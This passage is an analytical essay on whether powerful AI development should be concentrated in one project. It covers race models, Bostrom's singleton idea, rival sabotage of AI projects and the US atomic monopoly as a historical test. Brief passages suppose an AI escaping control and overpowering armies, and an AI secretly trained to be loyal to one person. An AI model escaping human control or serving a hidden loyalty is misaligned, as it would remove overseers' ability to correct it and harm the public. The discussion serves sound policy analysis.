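Peter Thiel, who co-founded Palantir, thinks that concentrating power to prevent a catastrophe may be worse than the risk itself. In an interview with Ross Douthat of the *New York Times*, quoted by d'Ancona, he said that people's default answer to existential risks is "one-world governance", and argued that anyone worried about those risks should also worry about "the one-world totalitarian state". In Thiel's religious terms, the Antichrist would come to power by talking about catastrophe and promising safety.

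An interviewer for the Hoover Institution had already raised Bostrom's proposal with Thiel. According to the transcript in The Singju Post, the interviewer read out a version of Bostrom's call for "effective global governance" and compared it with a 1946 film that presented the choice as atomic destruction or one world. The comparison is partly fair because Bostrom thinks some black balls would require a world authority. But his conclusion applies only if such a technology exists, and he lists many of the dangers of world government that worry Thiel.

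Readers can accept the core of Thiel's objection without sharing his theology. While other countries exist, people can flee a bad government, and those countries can oppose it or show a better way to live. A world state would remove all three protections. If it used surveillance like Bostrom's Panopticon, its citizens could hardly organise a revolt.

Thiel weakens the objection by applying it too widely. Reason (2025) reports that in a lecture he described tax treaties, financial surveillance and sanctions as features of an "Antichrist-like system". Yet governments have made tax treaties for about a century without merging into one state. Fortune (2026) observes that Thiel turns a policy disagreement into a cosmic one by casting climate activists and AI safety researchers as the Antichrist's followers. This makes it hard to ask whether a particular treaty, such as one on DNA suppliers, would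 do more good than harm. The Hoover Institution's summary says he favours "balanced globalization", so he presumably accepts some international cooperation.

Suppose, using the earlier numbers, that replacing twenty holders with a single world authority would cut the chance of a disaster from 9.5% to 0.5%. If a permanent tyranny is as bad as the disaster, the change makes matters worse once the authority has more than a 9% chance of becoming one. If the tyranny is twice as bad, the threshold falls to 4.5%. A tyranny might well be worse than the disaster, because civilization could recover from many of the disasters that Bostrom counts as devastation, but a world tyranny with total surveillance might never end.

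## The safety argument from ending the race

Twenty developers could all be sane, honest and skilled and still cause a disaster if each was afraid that another would finish first. Testing takes time, and a developer that stops to test may lose. Some people therefore want to concentrate control of AI to end the race. If only one project existed, or if one was so far ahead that nobody could catch it, it could take the time to be careful.

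In this argument, the danger comes from the rivalry itself, so removing the rivals should make whoever remains behave better. Its supporters only need a holder that is no longer in a hurry, so they don't have to find an unusually virtuous one.

### Two teams in a hurry

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, turned this worry into a small mathematical model. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and the result depends on four things:

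- **Capability (c)** is a team's skill. It can be anything from 0 to a maximum called μ, with every value equally likely. When μ is large, skill matters much more than cutting corners.
- **Safety (s)** is the level of precautions that a team chooses, from 0 for none to 1 for complete safety.
- **Enmity (e)** is how much a team minds losing. At 0 it does not care who succeeds, and at 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.
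- **The winner** is the team with the highest value of c − s. Its AI works safely with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e and a disaster at 0.

If two teams have μ = 1 and e = 1, and neither knows how capable either of them is, each has a 50% chance of winning when both take complete precautions. If one team then lowers its safety from 1 to 0.99, its chance of winning rises by about one percentage point, which is worth about 0.01 to it. But in the half of cases it would have won anyway, it now runs a 1% risk of disaster, which lowers its expected payoff by 0.005. The gain is twice the loss, so the team cuts its precautions, and its rival does the same.

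Both teams keep cutting safety until s = 0.5. Half of all wins then end in disaster, so a win is worth half as much. The gain from another small cut has fallen to 0.005, which equals the loss from the added risk. This is a Nash equilibrium, meaning neither team can do better by changing its own choice. The chance of a disaster is now 50%, and each team still wins half the time, as it would have if both had stayed careful.

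For n teams that know nothing about anyone's capability, the general result is:

s = μ / (e × n), up to a maximum of 1

With five teams instead of two, safety falls to 0.2 and the risk of disaster rises to 80%. If there are two teams with half the enmity, both take full precautions and the risk disappears. Because the formula multiplies enmity by the number of teams, a merger that cut six teams to two would not improve safety if it also tripled the enmity between the remaining teams.

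### When more rivals or more knowledge raise the risk

The results change when teams know more. These figures give the chance of a disaster when enmity is 1, calculated from the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues.

| Maximum capability (μ) | Teams | Nobody knows any team's capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
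| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 3 | 2 | 0% | 15% | 30% |
| 3 | 5 | 40% | 50% | 54% |
| 10 | 2 | 0% | 1.3% | 9.7% |
| 10 | 5 | 0% | 0.5% | 22% |

More teams usually mean more danger, except when capability matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability. Only weak teams then skimp on safety, and a weak team is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. The risk therefore falls from 1.3% to 0.5% as the number of teams rises from two to five.

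Knowledge is dangerous in this model because the leading team learns how close its nearest rival is. When every team's capability is public, the most capable team always wins, but its safety level is its lead divided by the enmity. With an enmity of 1, a team that leads by 0.3 takes only 30% of the possible precautions, while a team that leads by 1 or more can take all of them. This supports seeking a large lead even if rivals remain.

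Ignorance is always safest in the model, but full knowledge can be safer than partial knowledge when the teams are fairly friendly. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 0.5, the risk is 56% if each team knows only its own capability and 42% if everything is public. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can make it harder for teams to trust one another and reach an agreement.

Newer work gives a stronger reason for openness. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) summarises a model by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance and both suffer if there is a disaster. Their race can go on for ever if the risk is low, but not if it is high. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a safe pace, because a firm can reward a rival's restraint only if it can see it. The two models reach different conclusions about information mainly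 because Armstrong's teams choose their precautions once, while these firms watch and respond to each other.

*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) adds the realistic complication that companies have more capable systems inside their laboratories than they have released. In its model, rivals can observe these internal capabilities only after a delay, so a company could believe that everyone is holding back when a competitor has already moved ahead.

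*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) also provides a little experimental evidence. In its simplified race, a player's position and the opponent's behaviour both affected how safely people played, and falling behind led to unsafe choices. But these findings came from exploratory analyses that were not preregistered, and players who took risks endangered only themselves. A real developer who takes risks also endangers everyone else, which might make it more cautious, or less cautious if it ignores harm to others.

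A sole developer might still be unsafe. In the 2013 model, a team without rivals takes full precautions because it has nothing to gain by cutting them, and full precautions always work. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* separates three sources of haste: impatience for the rewards, indifference to harm to others, and competition. Merging all the developers would remove the competition, but a monopolist can still be impatient or indifferent.

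### One project, or a lead nobody can challenge

Bostrom gave the most general form of the proposal in 2006, when he introduced the term "singleton" for a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a world republic, a dictatorship or a superintelligent machine, so long as it can prevent challenges to its supremacy. It would have no arms races because it would have no rivals. Bostrom did not claim that every singleton would be good, and he pointed out that if one went wrong, so would the whole of civilization.

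In *Superintelligence* (2014) he explained how an AI project might become one. It would first need a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to prevail over all rivals together. Whether it gets that advantage depends on how its lead compares with the time AI takes to go from roughly human ability to far beyond it. If that takes several years, a rival six months behind will go through the same stages soon afterwards. If it takes a few weeks, the leader will finish before that rival starts.

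Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wants the United States to have such an advantage. In his 2024 essay *Situational Awareness*, he predicted that by about 2027 or 2028 the government would be running some form of AGI project with the leading laboratories. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes his reason for thinking it so important to be first: "those who have it will wield complete dominance over those who don't".

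Aschenbrenner also makes a safety argument. He argues that a country that leads by a year or two could spend some of that time making its AI controllable, but a country that leads by only two months could not. This fits well with the 2013 model, in which the leading team becomes safer as its lead grows. In 2024, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, also recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to race to AGI.

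Other proposals would keep the lead without giving it to one government. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, suggests a public-private partnership between the United States, its allies and the AI companies. He ranks this above a private project and a purely American one for legitimacy, safety, peacefulness and resistance to misuse. He ranks it second to the American project for security against theft, and last of the three for feasibility.

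The allies would contribute industry as well as money. Belfield points out that American chip supplies depend on companies in the Netherlands, South Korea, Japan and Taiwan. Pooling these resources could give the partnership a clear lead, and so more time for testing. Allies could also withdraw if they disliked what the project was doing, although he expects the American government to make the final decisions.

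Belfield's rankings are his own judgements, and some of them depend on what China would think. He expects that including allies would make the project less threatening because it would be more open and better able to signal peaceful intentions. But officials in Beijing might see every country that makes advanced chips joining a project that excluded China. One of his arguments for involving governments, that frontier AI might become too expensive for companies, also looks weaker since Stargate was announced.

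Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, asks how the United States could make such a project safer, without taking a position on whether it should centralize. Her seven features include required pauses at set levels of risk, a board with binding powers and a group that develops ways to verify international agreements. She also wants the leadership to stay willing to give up on building AGI quickly if the evidence shows that nobody can do it safely. This would be hard for an organisation that was set up to win a race and whose funding might depend on the claim that China was about to overtake it.

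### How far ahead is the United States?

A lead helps safety only if it is long enough to use. At the start of 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the best Chinese models had trailed the best American ones by an average of about seven months since 2023, with gaps of four to fourteen months. The strongest Chinese models were still behind in the autumn of 2026.

A seven-month lead is long enough for some useful precautions. If Chinese companies kept to their current pace, American companies could observe Amodei's longest proposed wait, 90 days, for two successive models and still be about a month ahead. But they would lose their lead if they paused for two years to solve a difficult problem in controlling AI.

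The same seven-month lead could matter much more once AI does most AI research. If research then went ten times as fast, a country that reached this point seven months early could make progress that would previously have taken almost six years before its rival got there. That might be a decisive advantage, but it won't be if the speed-up is small or rivals can copy the results quickly.

Epoch's estimate has two weaknesses for this purpose. It compares released models, but what each side has in its laboratories matters most in a race. It also measures existing models rather than the ability to build the next ones. Export controls have made advanced chips scarce in China, and Liang Wenfeng, the founder of DeepSeek, said in 2024 that money had never been his company's problem, but the ban on chips was. China's real position could be weaker than its models suggest because of the chip shortage,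 or stronger because of theft, since whoever steals a model's weights catches up at once.

A country's lead also depends on whether its rival is trying to catch up. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, argue that China does not yet appear determined to race to superintelligence. If they are right, an American crash programme could start the race it was supposed to win. They warn that the rival could win such a race, that it could lead to war, and that humans could lose control of the AI. They want the United States to put safety first, both on its own and in cooperation with other countries.

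### Why a rival might sabotage the leader

A lead large enough to make one country safe from its rivals would leave those rivals at its mercy. In *Superintelligence Strategy*, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) therefore expect rivals to attack a project seeking such a lead before it succeeds. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang was then running Scale AI, a training-data company.

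They call their idea Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that deters nuclear powers from attacking each other. A rival has reason to fear a country that is racing towards superintelligence, because that country could lose control of its AI and endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. The rival could start by spying on the project, then secretly corrupt its training runs, openly attack its computers or power supply, and finally bomb its data centres. If every government expects this response, none should try for a monopoly.

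Hendrycks and colleagues think governments are already in this position, because large data centres are hard to protect. Building one underground could take three to five times as long, and its staff could still betray it. To keep the standoff stable, they want governments to make clear what they would attack and how, build data centres far from cities, and accept inspections that distinguish dangerous projects from ordinary AI services. They also want to keep advanced chips away from terrorists and small rogue states, so their plan would also leave the most powerful AI in few hands, though not in one country's.

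Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to doubt that governments would attack. Officials may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and cyberattacks may not be enough to stop a project. It is also hard to imagine China or the United States bombing a nuclear-armed rival over an activity that looks harmless. But they add that a government might take that risk if its rival's AI was visibly and rapidly improving itself. They also argue that a race would increase the danger of a war over Taiwan, which produces much of the world's supply of advanced chips.

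The nuclear record also gives mixed support to the idea. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s, but it did not attack, and China got its bomb. The Stuxnet computer worm later damaged Iranian centrifuges, but Iran went on enriching uranium. Sabotage may therefore delay a determined country without stopping it, and a threat will not deter a rival that doubts it.

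But even an unreliable threat weakens the case for a national project. Aschenbrenner's plan is safest if the United States can lead long enough to be careful. If a rival might attack at any time, the Americans have a reason to hurry, even though their lead was supposed to make hurrying unnecessary.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman argue that the reasons for racing to build superintelligence are also reasons not to race. Supporters of a race, they say, assume that superintelligence would give the first country to build it a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and act rationally to protect themselves. If both assumptions are true, China has as much reason to stop an American project as America has to start one.

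The project could avoid provoking China if it stayed secret, but its energy use, buildings and researchers' movements would probably reveal it. If Chinese spies can get in, they can steal enough to erase the project's lead. If they cannot, China's remaining option may be to attack. In one war game that Katzke and Futerman cite, players whose countries had fallen behind regularly started a military conflict, although war games are weak evidence because the players are in no real danger.

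If winning the race gives a country a decisive advantage, that country is also more likely to lose control of its AI. Slow improvement would give other countries time to catch up, so the AI would have to improve very quickly, leaving little time to learn how to control it. An AI that could defeat China's armed forces could also defeat America's if it escaped control. If it stayed under control, the few people in charge of it would have the same overwhelming power over other Americans, which would make a coup much easier.

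Katzke and Futerman still do not think that every country should simply hold back, and they give an example to show why. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10% risk of losing control, but that holding back leaves a 20% chance that China will build it. If the United States considers both outcomes equally terrible, it will build. Holding back would be better for it only if an agreement could reduce the chance that China builds superintelligence to below 10%.

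They call the situation a trust dilemma, in which each country would hold back if it believed that the other would too. In their illustration, each country gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. Let p be the chance that the rival holds back. Holding back is then worth 10p on average, and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p), so holding back is better when:

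10p > 1 + p, or p > 1/9

With these numbers, a country does better by not racing if it is more than about 11% confident that its rival won't race either. But this threshold depends heavily on the payoff from winning alone. If that payoff were 9 instead of 2, the threshold would rise to 50%. If it were more than 10, each country would do better by racing whatever the other did, and the situation would be a prisoner's dilemma.

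*Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) assumes that the AI race is a prisoner's dilemma. In its model, a country cares about its own AI capability minus a multiple of its rival's, because being dominated is an immediate danger and losing control of AI seems more distant. If safety work slows progress, both countries cut it to the minimum. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) argue instead, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence. The papers disagree partly about what governments fear. A government that became more worried about losing control of AI could decide to stop racing even if it trusted its rival no more than before.

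Katzke and Futerman's argument is strong against anyone who wants to race for a decisive advantage, but much weaker against someone who wants the United States to stay a little ahead in ordinary AI. Katzke and Futerman accept that this need not involve a race to superintelligence. They are also optimistic about verification, because they expect a superintelligence project to be easy to distinguish from civilian AI. That expectation looks doubtful in 2026, since the leading companies sell models to the public and use the same models to help develop the next ones.

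### Merging the Western projects

An international race would continue even if the United States merged its own AI projects. Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to powerful AI, examines four factors in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) to assess whether a merger would still make the world safer.

Merging American companies into one project would end the competition between them, though teams inside the project might still compete for influence. It would also end some of the safety work that rivals do now, when they examine one another's systems for faults and publish safety research to look responsible. Regulation could reduce the harmful competition without a merger.

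A single project could pool all the West's chips and so might get further ahead of China, which would give it time to slow down later. But it might become bureaucratic and less inventive, and China could respond by merging its own projects or blockading Taiwan. If the government had justified the project as a way to beat China, politicians might find it harder to pause at the crucial moment. In terms of the 2013 model, merging the Western projects would reduce the number of teams but could increase the enmity between those left.

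**Security of model weights.** A single project would have fewer security systems to defend, and the government would protect it better. The project would also be a more tempting target, and foreign spies might attack it earlier and harder. Forethought thinks a merger is more likely to keep the weights from terrorists than from China, which has the skill to steal them and would have a stronger motive.

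Ending the race with a single project could concentrate power. Companies that compete for customers have to sell them good models, but a sole project could keep its best systems for itself. Fewer outsiders would have the expertise to notice if someone had secretly trained the AI to be loyal to one person. The project would also work more closely with the government, which would make a coup more likely. Its designers could give it internal checks, but Forethought has not seen a plan that looks robust enough to restrain the project once it is powerful.

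Forethought concludes that it is very unclear whether a merger would be good or bad. A merger would have opposing effects on the race with China and on security, and nobody has measured them. The direction of its effects on domestic racing and concentration of power is clearer, but their size is still unclear. Forethought's best guess is that a merger would do more harm than good, because the extra concentration of power is dangerous and the benefits are probably small. It expects China to speed up in response, and thinks the government could regulate several companies and help them protect their models.

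That guess depends partly on how Forethought's researchers rank the dangers. They put the risk of catastrophe from AI with the wrong goals below 10%, and admit that a large enough risk could outweigh their worry about power. One of their reasons has also weakened. In 2024 they thought regulating the race between American companies was fairly feasible, but in the autumn of 2026 the main national arrangement was the voluntary White House Accord. If the choice is between one careful public project and several barely regulated companies, the case for a merger is stronger than they allowed. But the public project might not be careful, especially if the government running it had failed to regulate the companies.

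Forethought also denies that one project is bound to get a decisive advantage anyway. The government could make the leading company sell cheap access to models almost as good as its best. It could also make that company sell rival developers the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power, a measure that accounts for better algorithms as well as more chips. These rules would limit one developer's lead. But sharing weights would give thieves more places to steal them, and closer competition could bring back the rush that the merger was meant to end.

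## The atomic bomb as a test of concentrated control

From July 1945 to August 1949 the United States was the only country with the atomic bomb, the kind of monopoly on a powerful technology that supporters of a single AI project want. It tried to keep the technology to itself, but also offered to place it under international control on certain conditions. The results are one test of the arguments about competence, national greatness, sovereignty and safety, but they come from a single case, and one different decision in Washington or Moscow might have changed them.

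### How the government took control

In late 1941 President Roosevelt approved the effort to build an atomic bomb, and the Army took it over the next year. General Leslie Groves, who ran the Manhattan Project, built uranium plants at Oak Ridge in Tennessee, plutonium reactors at Hanford in Washington State and a weapons laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico. The project cost about $2 billion and at its peak employed some 130,000 people, most of whom did not know what they were making. Few members of Congress knew what the money was for. Harry Truman got his first full briefing on the project almost two weeks after he became President.

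In October 1945 the War Department backed a bill that would have given military officers a large role in running atomic energy after the war. Many of the project's scientists lobbied against it, and a rival bill by Senator Brien McMahon became the Atomic Energy Act of August 1946. It put five civilian commissioners in charge and gave them a near-total monopoly:

- The commission owned all fissionable material, the uranium and plutonium that can sustain a chain reaction, and nearly every plant that could make it.
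- Nobody could patent an invention that was useful only for atomic weapons.
- Information about making weapons, fissionable material or atomic power was secret from the moment anyone thought of it, even a private scientist working alone. A court could impose the death penalty for passing it on with intent to injure the United States.
- The commission could not share such information with other countries, including Britain, which had helped to build the bomb.

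The commission also held the finished bombs. In 1948 the military asked for them and Truman refused, because he did not regard the bomb as an ordinary weapon. But during the Korean War he transferred nine bomb cores to the Air Force, and by the end of the 1950s the armed services held most of the stockpile. Civilian custody was practical while bombs were few and took days to assemble, but the commission lost custody of most of them as commanders wanted to be able to use them at short notice.

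Secrecy also kept the president ignorant of his own arsenal. In April 1947 the new commissioners told Truman how few usable bombs the country had. They considered the number so sensitive that they left it blank in their written report and gave it to him aloud. By then he had been dealing with Stalin for well over a year as the head of the world's only atomic power without knowing that number.

### How long the monopoly lasted

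Vannevar Bush and James Conant, who directed American wartime science, predicted in September 1944 that the American and British lead would last no more than three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*. Groves expected it to last as long as twenty. In *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the period's lessons for AI governance, Zaidi and Dafoe (2021) trace his confidence to his belief that the Soviet Union had too little high-grade uranium and to his low opinion of Russian industry, which he wrote used axle grease where Americans used fine lubricating oils. A joke in wartime Washington reflected the same low opinion, claiming that the Russians did not know how to make a suitcase in which to deliver a bomb.

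The Soviet Union tested its first bomb on 29 August 1949. Three weeks later an American intelligence estimate still gave mid-1953 as the most likely date.

Bush, Conant and Groves all worked on the project and had access to the same secrets. Officials mostly believed the longer estimates, which also gave them a reason to keep the monopoly. The government had competent forecasters but did not listen to them, which weakens the argument that putting experts close to power is enough.

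Espionage helped end the monopoly but was not the main cause. Klaus Fuchs, a German-born physicist in the British team at Los Alamos, gave Soviet agents a detailed description of the plutonium bomb. Theodore Hall, a young American physicist, gave them another, which helped them check the first. The first Soviet bomb was a close copy of the American one. The historian David Holloway estimated that the spies saved the Soviet Union one or two years. Soviet engineers still had to find uranium and build reactors, and for much of the time uranium supply limited their progress more than scientific ideas did.

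The American government itself revealed some of what it knew. In August 1945, with Groves's support, it published an account of the project by the physicist Henry Smyth, meant to show scientists what they could safely discuss. The Soviet secret police had it translated and printed 30,000 copies. The first edition mentioned an unexpected "poisoning" of the Hanford reactors, in which a by-product absorbed neutrons and stalled the reaction. Groves cut the passage from the second edition. Zaidi and Dafoe recount that Soviet officials compared the two editions and noticed the cut.

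### A single owner for the world's uranium

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson to study how the world might control atomic energy. The committee asked five consultants for a plan. David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, chaired the group, and the physicist Robert Oppenheimer was its most influential member. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) set out their plan and is usually called the Acheson-Lilienthal report.

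The consultants began by trying to design a system in which nations would promise not to build bombs and inspectors would check. They gave it up for four reasons:

1. Producing atomic fuel and producing bomb material are nearly the same process, so inspectors would have to judge what a nation meant to do with the output.
2. A single uranium separation plant would need about 300 inspectors, who would have to question its staff of every rank. They would also have to keep track of where scientists worked.
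3. Able people would not want such a dreary job, and inspectors who did no research would soon fail to recognise a new kind of plant.
4. Each nation would suspect the others of cheating, and the suspicion would be a reason to cheat first.

The consultants proposed instead that an international Atomic Development Authority should own the world's uranium mines and run every plant that could make material for bombs. If any nation opened its own uranium mine, that alone would be a violation and a warning, so nobody would have to judge the nation's intentions. The plan was possible because bombs needed uranium. If atomic energy could come from clay or iron, the consultants wrote, protection would be "vastly more difficult".

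An Authority with all those plants would be very powerful, and the consultants planned for its failure. They accepted that it could not defend a plant against the army of the surrounding country, so they wanted to spread its plants and stockpiles among many countries in a "strategic balance". If one government seized those on its soil, others could seize the ones on theirs and be no worse off. The Authority would have had a legal monopoly, but the physical means of making bombs would have been in many countries. The consultants also wanted to leave research reactors and medical isotopes to nations and private bodies, to avoid centralising more than safety required. Few later proposals for a single AI project provide as well for the project's collapse or capture.

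The consultants thought that the Authority could "denature" its fuel so that nations could run power stations on it but not make bombs from it. Zaidi and Dafoe point out that this does not work. The rest of the plan depended on the distinction between safe and dangerous activities, which was therefore less clear than it seemed.

### What Baruch changed and why Stalin refused

Truman chose Bernard Baruch, a 75-year-old financier, to present the American proposal to the United Nations. Baruch kept much of the report, including the Authority's sole right to study atomic explosives, but he changed the terms that mattered most to Moscow. Five days after Baruch's speech, the Soviet delegate Andrei Gromyko offered a different plan.

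| | Acheson-Lilienthal report | Baruch plan | Gromyko plan |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uranium mines | The Authority owns and works them | The Authority has "dominion" over supplies, with different controls for different deposits | Nations keep them |
| Dangerous plants | The Authority owns and runs them | The Authority manages or owns them | Nations keep them but may not make weapons |
| Violations | A clear early warning, after which other nations decide what to do | Penalties fixed in advance, "immediate, swift, and sure" | Each nation punishes violators under its own laws |
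| Security Council veto | Not discussed | No veto to protect a violator | The veto stays |
| American bombs | The United States gives them up at a later stage, to be negotiated | It gives them up once controls and punishments are working | It destroys them within three months of the treaty taking effect |

Baruch (1946), in *The Baruch Plan*, called punishment the heart of the matter. He argued that a nation that seized one of the Authority's plants might have a bomb within a year, too soon for a long debate in the Security Council. Abolishing the veto on punishment, as he proposed, would probably have achieved little, because the only real penalty for a great power was war, which other countries could wage without the Security Council's approval.

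The order of the steps was a better reason for the Soviet Union to object. An early survey of the world's uranium would have revealed Soviet resources while the Americans still had their bombs, and the Americans could then have abandoned the process. Henry Wallace, Truman's Commerce Secretary, complained that the Soviet Union had only two cards, the secrecy of its research and of its uranium, and that the United States wanted to see both before deciding whether to play. Zaidi and Dafoe treat the early survey as one of Baruch's changes, but Barnard and colleagues had also wanted the Authority to deal with raw materials first, so a more tactful American delegate would have faced the same objection.

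Better terms would probably not have persuaded Stalin. In August 1945 he had ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the country. He approved a call for permanent international inspection in November 1946, after a scientific adviser to the Soviet delegation had warned that the Soviet Union seemed to oppose all verification. But the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, which draws on papers from Stalin's files, finds no sign in this approval that he thought an agreement was possible or desirable. Forty years later, Gromyko said he was certain Stalin would not have given up his own bomb.

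American leaders were also reluctant. They were bringing their troops home and, as OSTI's *international control* explains, would not give up the bomb while a large Soviet army remained in Europe unless they got adequate controls in return. Less than three weeks after Baruch's speech, the Navy began a series of atomic tests at Bikini Atoll. At the end of December, ten members of the UN's atomic energy commission voted for Baruch's plan and two, the Soviet Union and Poland, abstained. The plan could not succeed without Soviet support, because the Soviet Union could veto it in the Security Council.

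Any inspection thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have shown them what to bomb. People who want an international body to run the only AGI project face the same difficulty. Even if a single trusted holder would be safest in the end, getting there requires the leading country to give up an advantage and the others to expose their weaknesses while it still has that advantage.

### Russell's case for an ultimatum

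The philosopher Bertrand Russell thought that the United States should force the issue while it could. In articles, speeches and letters between 1945 and 1948 he argued roughly as follows:

1. A war in which both sides had atomic bombs would destroy civilization.
2. Only a world government with a monopoly of the main weapons could prevent such a war for good.
3. The Soviet Union would soon have the bomb, after which nobody could compel it to join.
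4. Therefore the United States and its allies should form such a government now and press the Soviet Union to accept it, under threat of war if necessary.

Russell expected Stalin to give in. If Stalin refused, Russell thought an immediate war would be terrible, but less terrible than a later one.

The war he feared has not happened, but this does not refute him. Suppose an ultimatum had a 50% chance of causing a war that killed 20 million people, or 10 million expected deaths, and a later war between two nuclear powers would kill a billion. If the ultimatum would have removed the danger of the later war, it was the better choice as long as the chance of that war was above 1%. President Kennedy is said to have put the chance of war during the Cuban missile crisis of 1962 at between one in three and even.

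The better objection is that the ultimatum might have failed. In 1947 the United States had fewer than 20 bombs. The Soviet Union had just defeated Germany despite losing more than 20 million people, and its army could probably have overrun Western Europe. Even a monopoly on the most powerful weapon in the world did not give the United States a decisive strategic advantage. The calculation also leaves out what sort of world government an atomic threat would have produced, and how long its unwilling members would have tolerated it.

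In a 1959 BBC interview, Russell, by then president of the Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament, admitted that he had favoured threatening war and said he did not repent of it. He saw no contradiction, because the threat would have been suicidal once both sides had the bomb.

### Competence: the advice against the hydrogen bomb

After the Soviet test, American officials had to decide whether to rush to build a hydrogen bomb, which could be hundreds of times as powerful as the one that destroyed Hiroshima. The Atomic Energy Commission asked its scientific advisers, chaired by Oppenheimer. In October 1949 all eight who attended advised against a crash programme. Six wrote that nobody should ever build the weapon, because it might become an instrument of genocide. The other two, Enrico Fermi and Isidor Rabi, called it "an evil thing considered in any light" and wanted the United States to invite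 other countries to renounce it too. The commissioners agreed with the advisers by three to two.

Other scientists, including Edward Teller and Ernest Lawrence, lobbied for the hydrogen bomb. On 31 January 1950 Truman met a committee of three senior officials for about seven minutes. He asked whether the Russians could build it, heard that they could, and told the commission to go ahead. The United States tested a hydrogen bomb in November 1952. The Soviet Union tested a partly thermonuclear device the next year and a full hydrogen bomb in November 1955.

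The advisers were right that nobody yet had a workable design for a hydrogen bomb, and Teller and Stanislaw Ulam found one only in 1951. They were probably wrong to hope that American restraint would influence Stalin. Andrei Sakharov, who helped to design the Soviet bomb and later became a dissident, wrote that Soviet leaders would have seen it as a trick or a sign of weakness. As Dahl would have expected, the country's best physicists judged the physics well, but the decision depended on Stalin's intentions and on whether any country should own such a weapon. The advisers' probable mistake about Stalin does not show that Truman decided well, since he hardly examined the alternatives, and the public could not examine them at all because the advice was secret.

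Four years later the commission took away Oppenheimer's security clearance. His opposition to the hydrogen bomb had been one of the charges against him, so other advisers had reason to think that disagreeing was risky.

The experts could be badly wrong even on technical questions. In March 1954 they expected a hydrogen bomb test at Bikini to yield about six megatons. It yielded 15 because one form of lithium in the bomb, which they had assumed would hardly react, added to the explosion. Fallout landed on inhabited islands and on a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew died. The islanders had not chosen the officials who approved the test. The United States governed the Marshall Islands on behalf of the United Nations and had a duty to protect their people.

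### Greatness: what the monopoly was worth

While it was the only country with the bomb, the United States had the kind of lead that believers in national greatness want, but the lead gave it less influence than many had hoped. Secretary of State James Byrnes turned to international control late in 1945 partly because, according to Zaidi and Dafoe, the bomb was not helping him in negotiations with Moscow. Communists took power in Czechoslovakia in February 1948, and that June the Soviet Union blockaded West Berlin. The threat of atomic bombing let the United States send most of its soldiers home and may have stopped Stalin from doing worse, but it did not make him do what Washington wanted.

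The bomb's prestige also encouraged other countries to want one. When British ministers discussed the cost of an atomic programme in October 1946, Foreign Secretary Ernest Bevin said he did not want any successor to be talked to by an American Secretary of State as he had just been. According to an official who was there, he wanted a bomb with "the bloody Union Jack on top of it". Britain tested one in October 1952. Congress had helped turn a partner into another nuclear power by refusing to share information in the 1946 Act. France followed in 1960 and China in 1964.

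### Sovereignty: from state control to one person's control

States have successfully kept a monopoly on the weapon itself. No company, rebel army or terrorist group is known to have had an atomic bomb. Thompson compares Anthropic to a private company that had built nuclear weapons, but history offers no such case, because the American government owned the technology from the beginning.

The government kept its monopoly on the weapon without owning the whole nuclear industry. Congress loosened state control of the civilian technology by letting companies own reactors under licence in 1954 and own the fuel ten years later.

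Hobbes and Locke disagreed about how far a sovereign should divide its power, and the United States hardly divides its power over nuclear weapons. On 10 August 1945, the day after Nagasaki, Truman ordered that no more atomic bombs be dropped without his express authority. The order restrained the military, which had been free to use each bomb as it became ready. Presidential control has since come to mean that one person can start a nuclear war. Congress has no part in the decision, and Arms Control Wonk's *The Well-Read Wonk on Democracy & the Bomb* (2016) calls any use of the weapons an essentially authoritarian decision, even in a democracy. According to van Buuren's *The democratic cost of nuclear weapons*, Richard Nixon remarked in 1974 that he could pick up a telephone and in 25 minutes millions of people would be dead. About the same time, the Air Force discharged Harold Hering, a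 major training to launch missiles, after he asked how he could know that an order came from a sane president.

Elaine Scarry, a professor of literature at Harvard, made the fullest case against this arrangement in *Thermonuclear Monarchy* (2014). She argues that an ordinary war needs a legislature to declare it and thousands of soldiers to fight it, and either can refuse. In her view, the US Constitution protects both kinds of refusal by giving Congress the power to declare war and, in the Second Amendment, by spreading the bearing of arms across the population. A nuclear weapon lets a few people kill millions without the consent of either the legislature or the soldiers. Scarry concludes that a country cannot keep both nuclear weapons and its constitution, and should get rid of the weapons.

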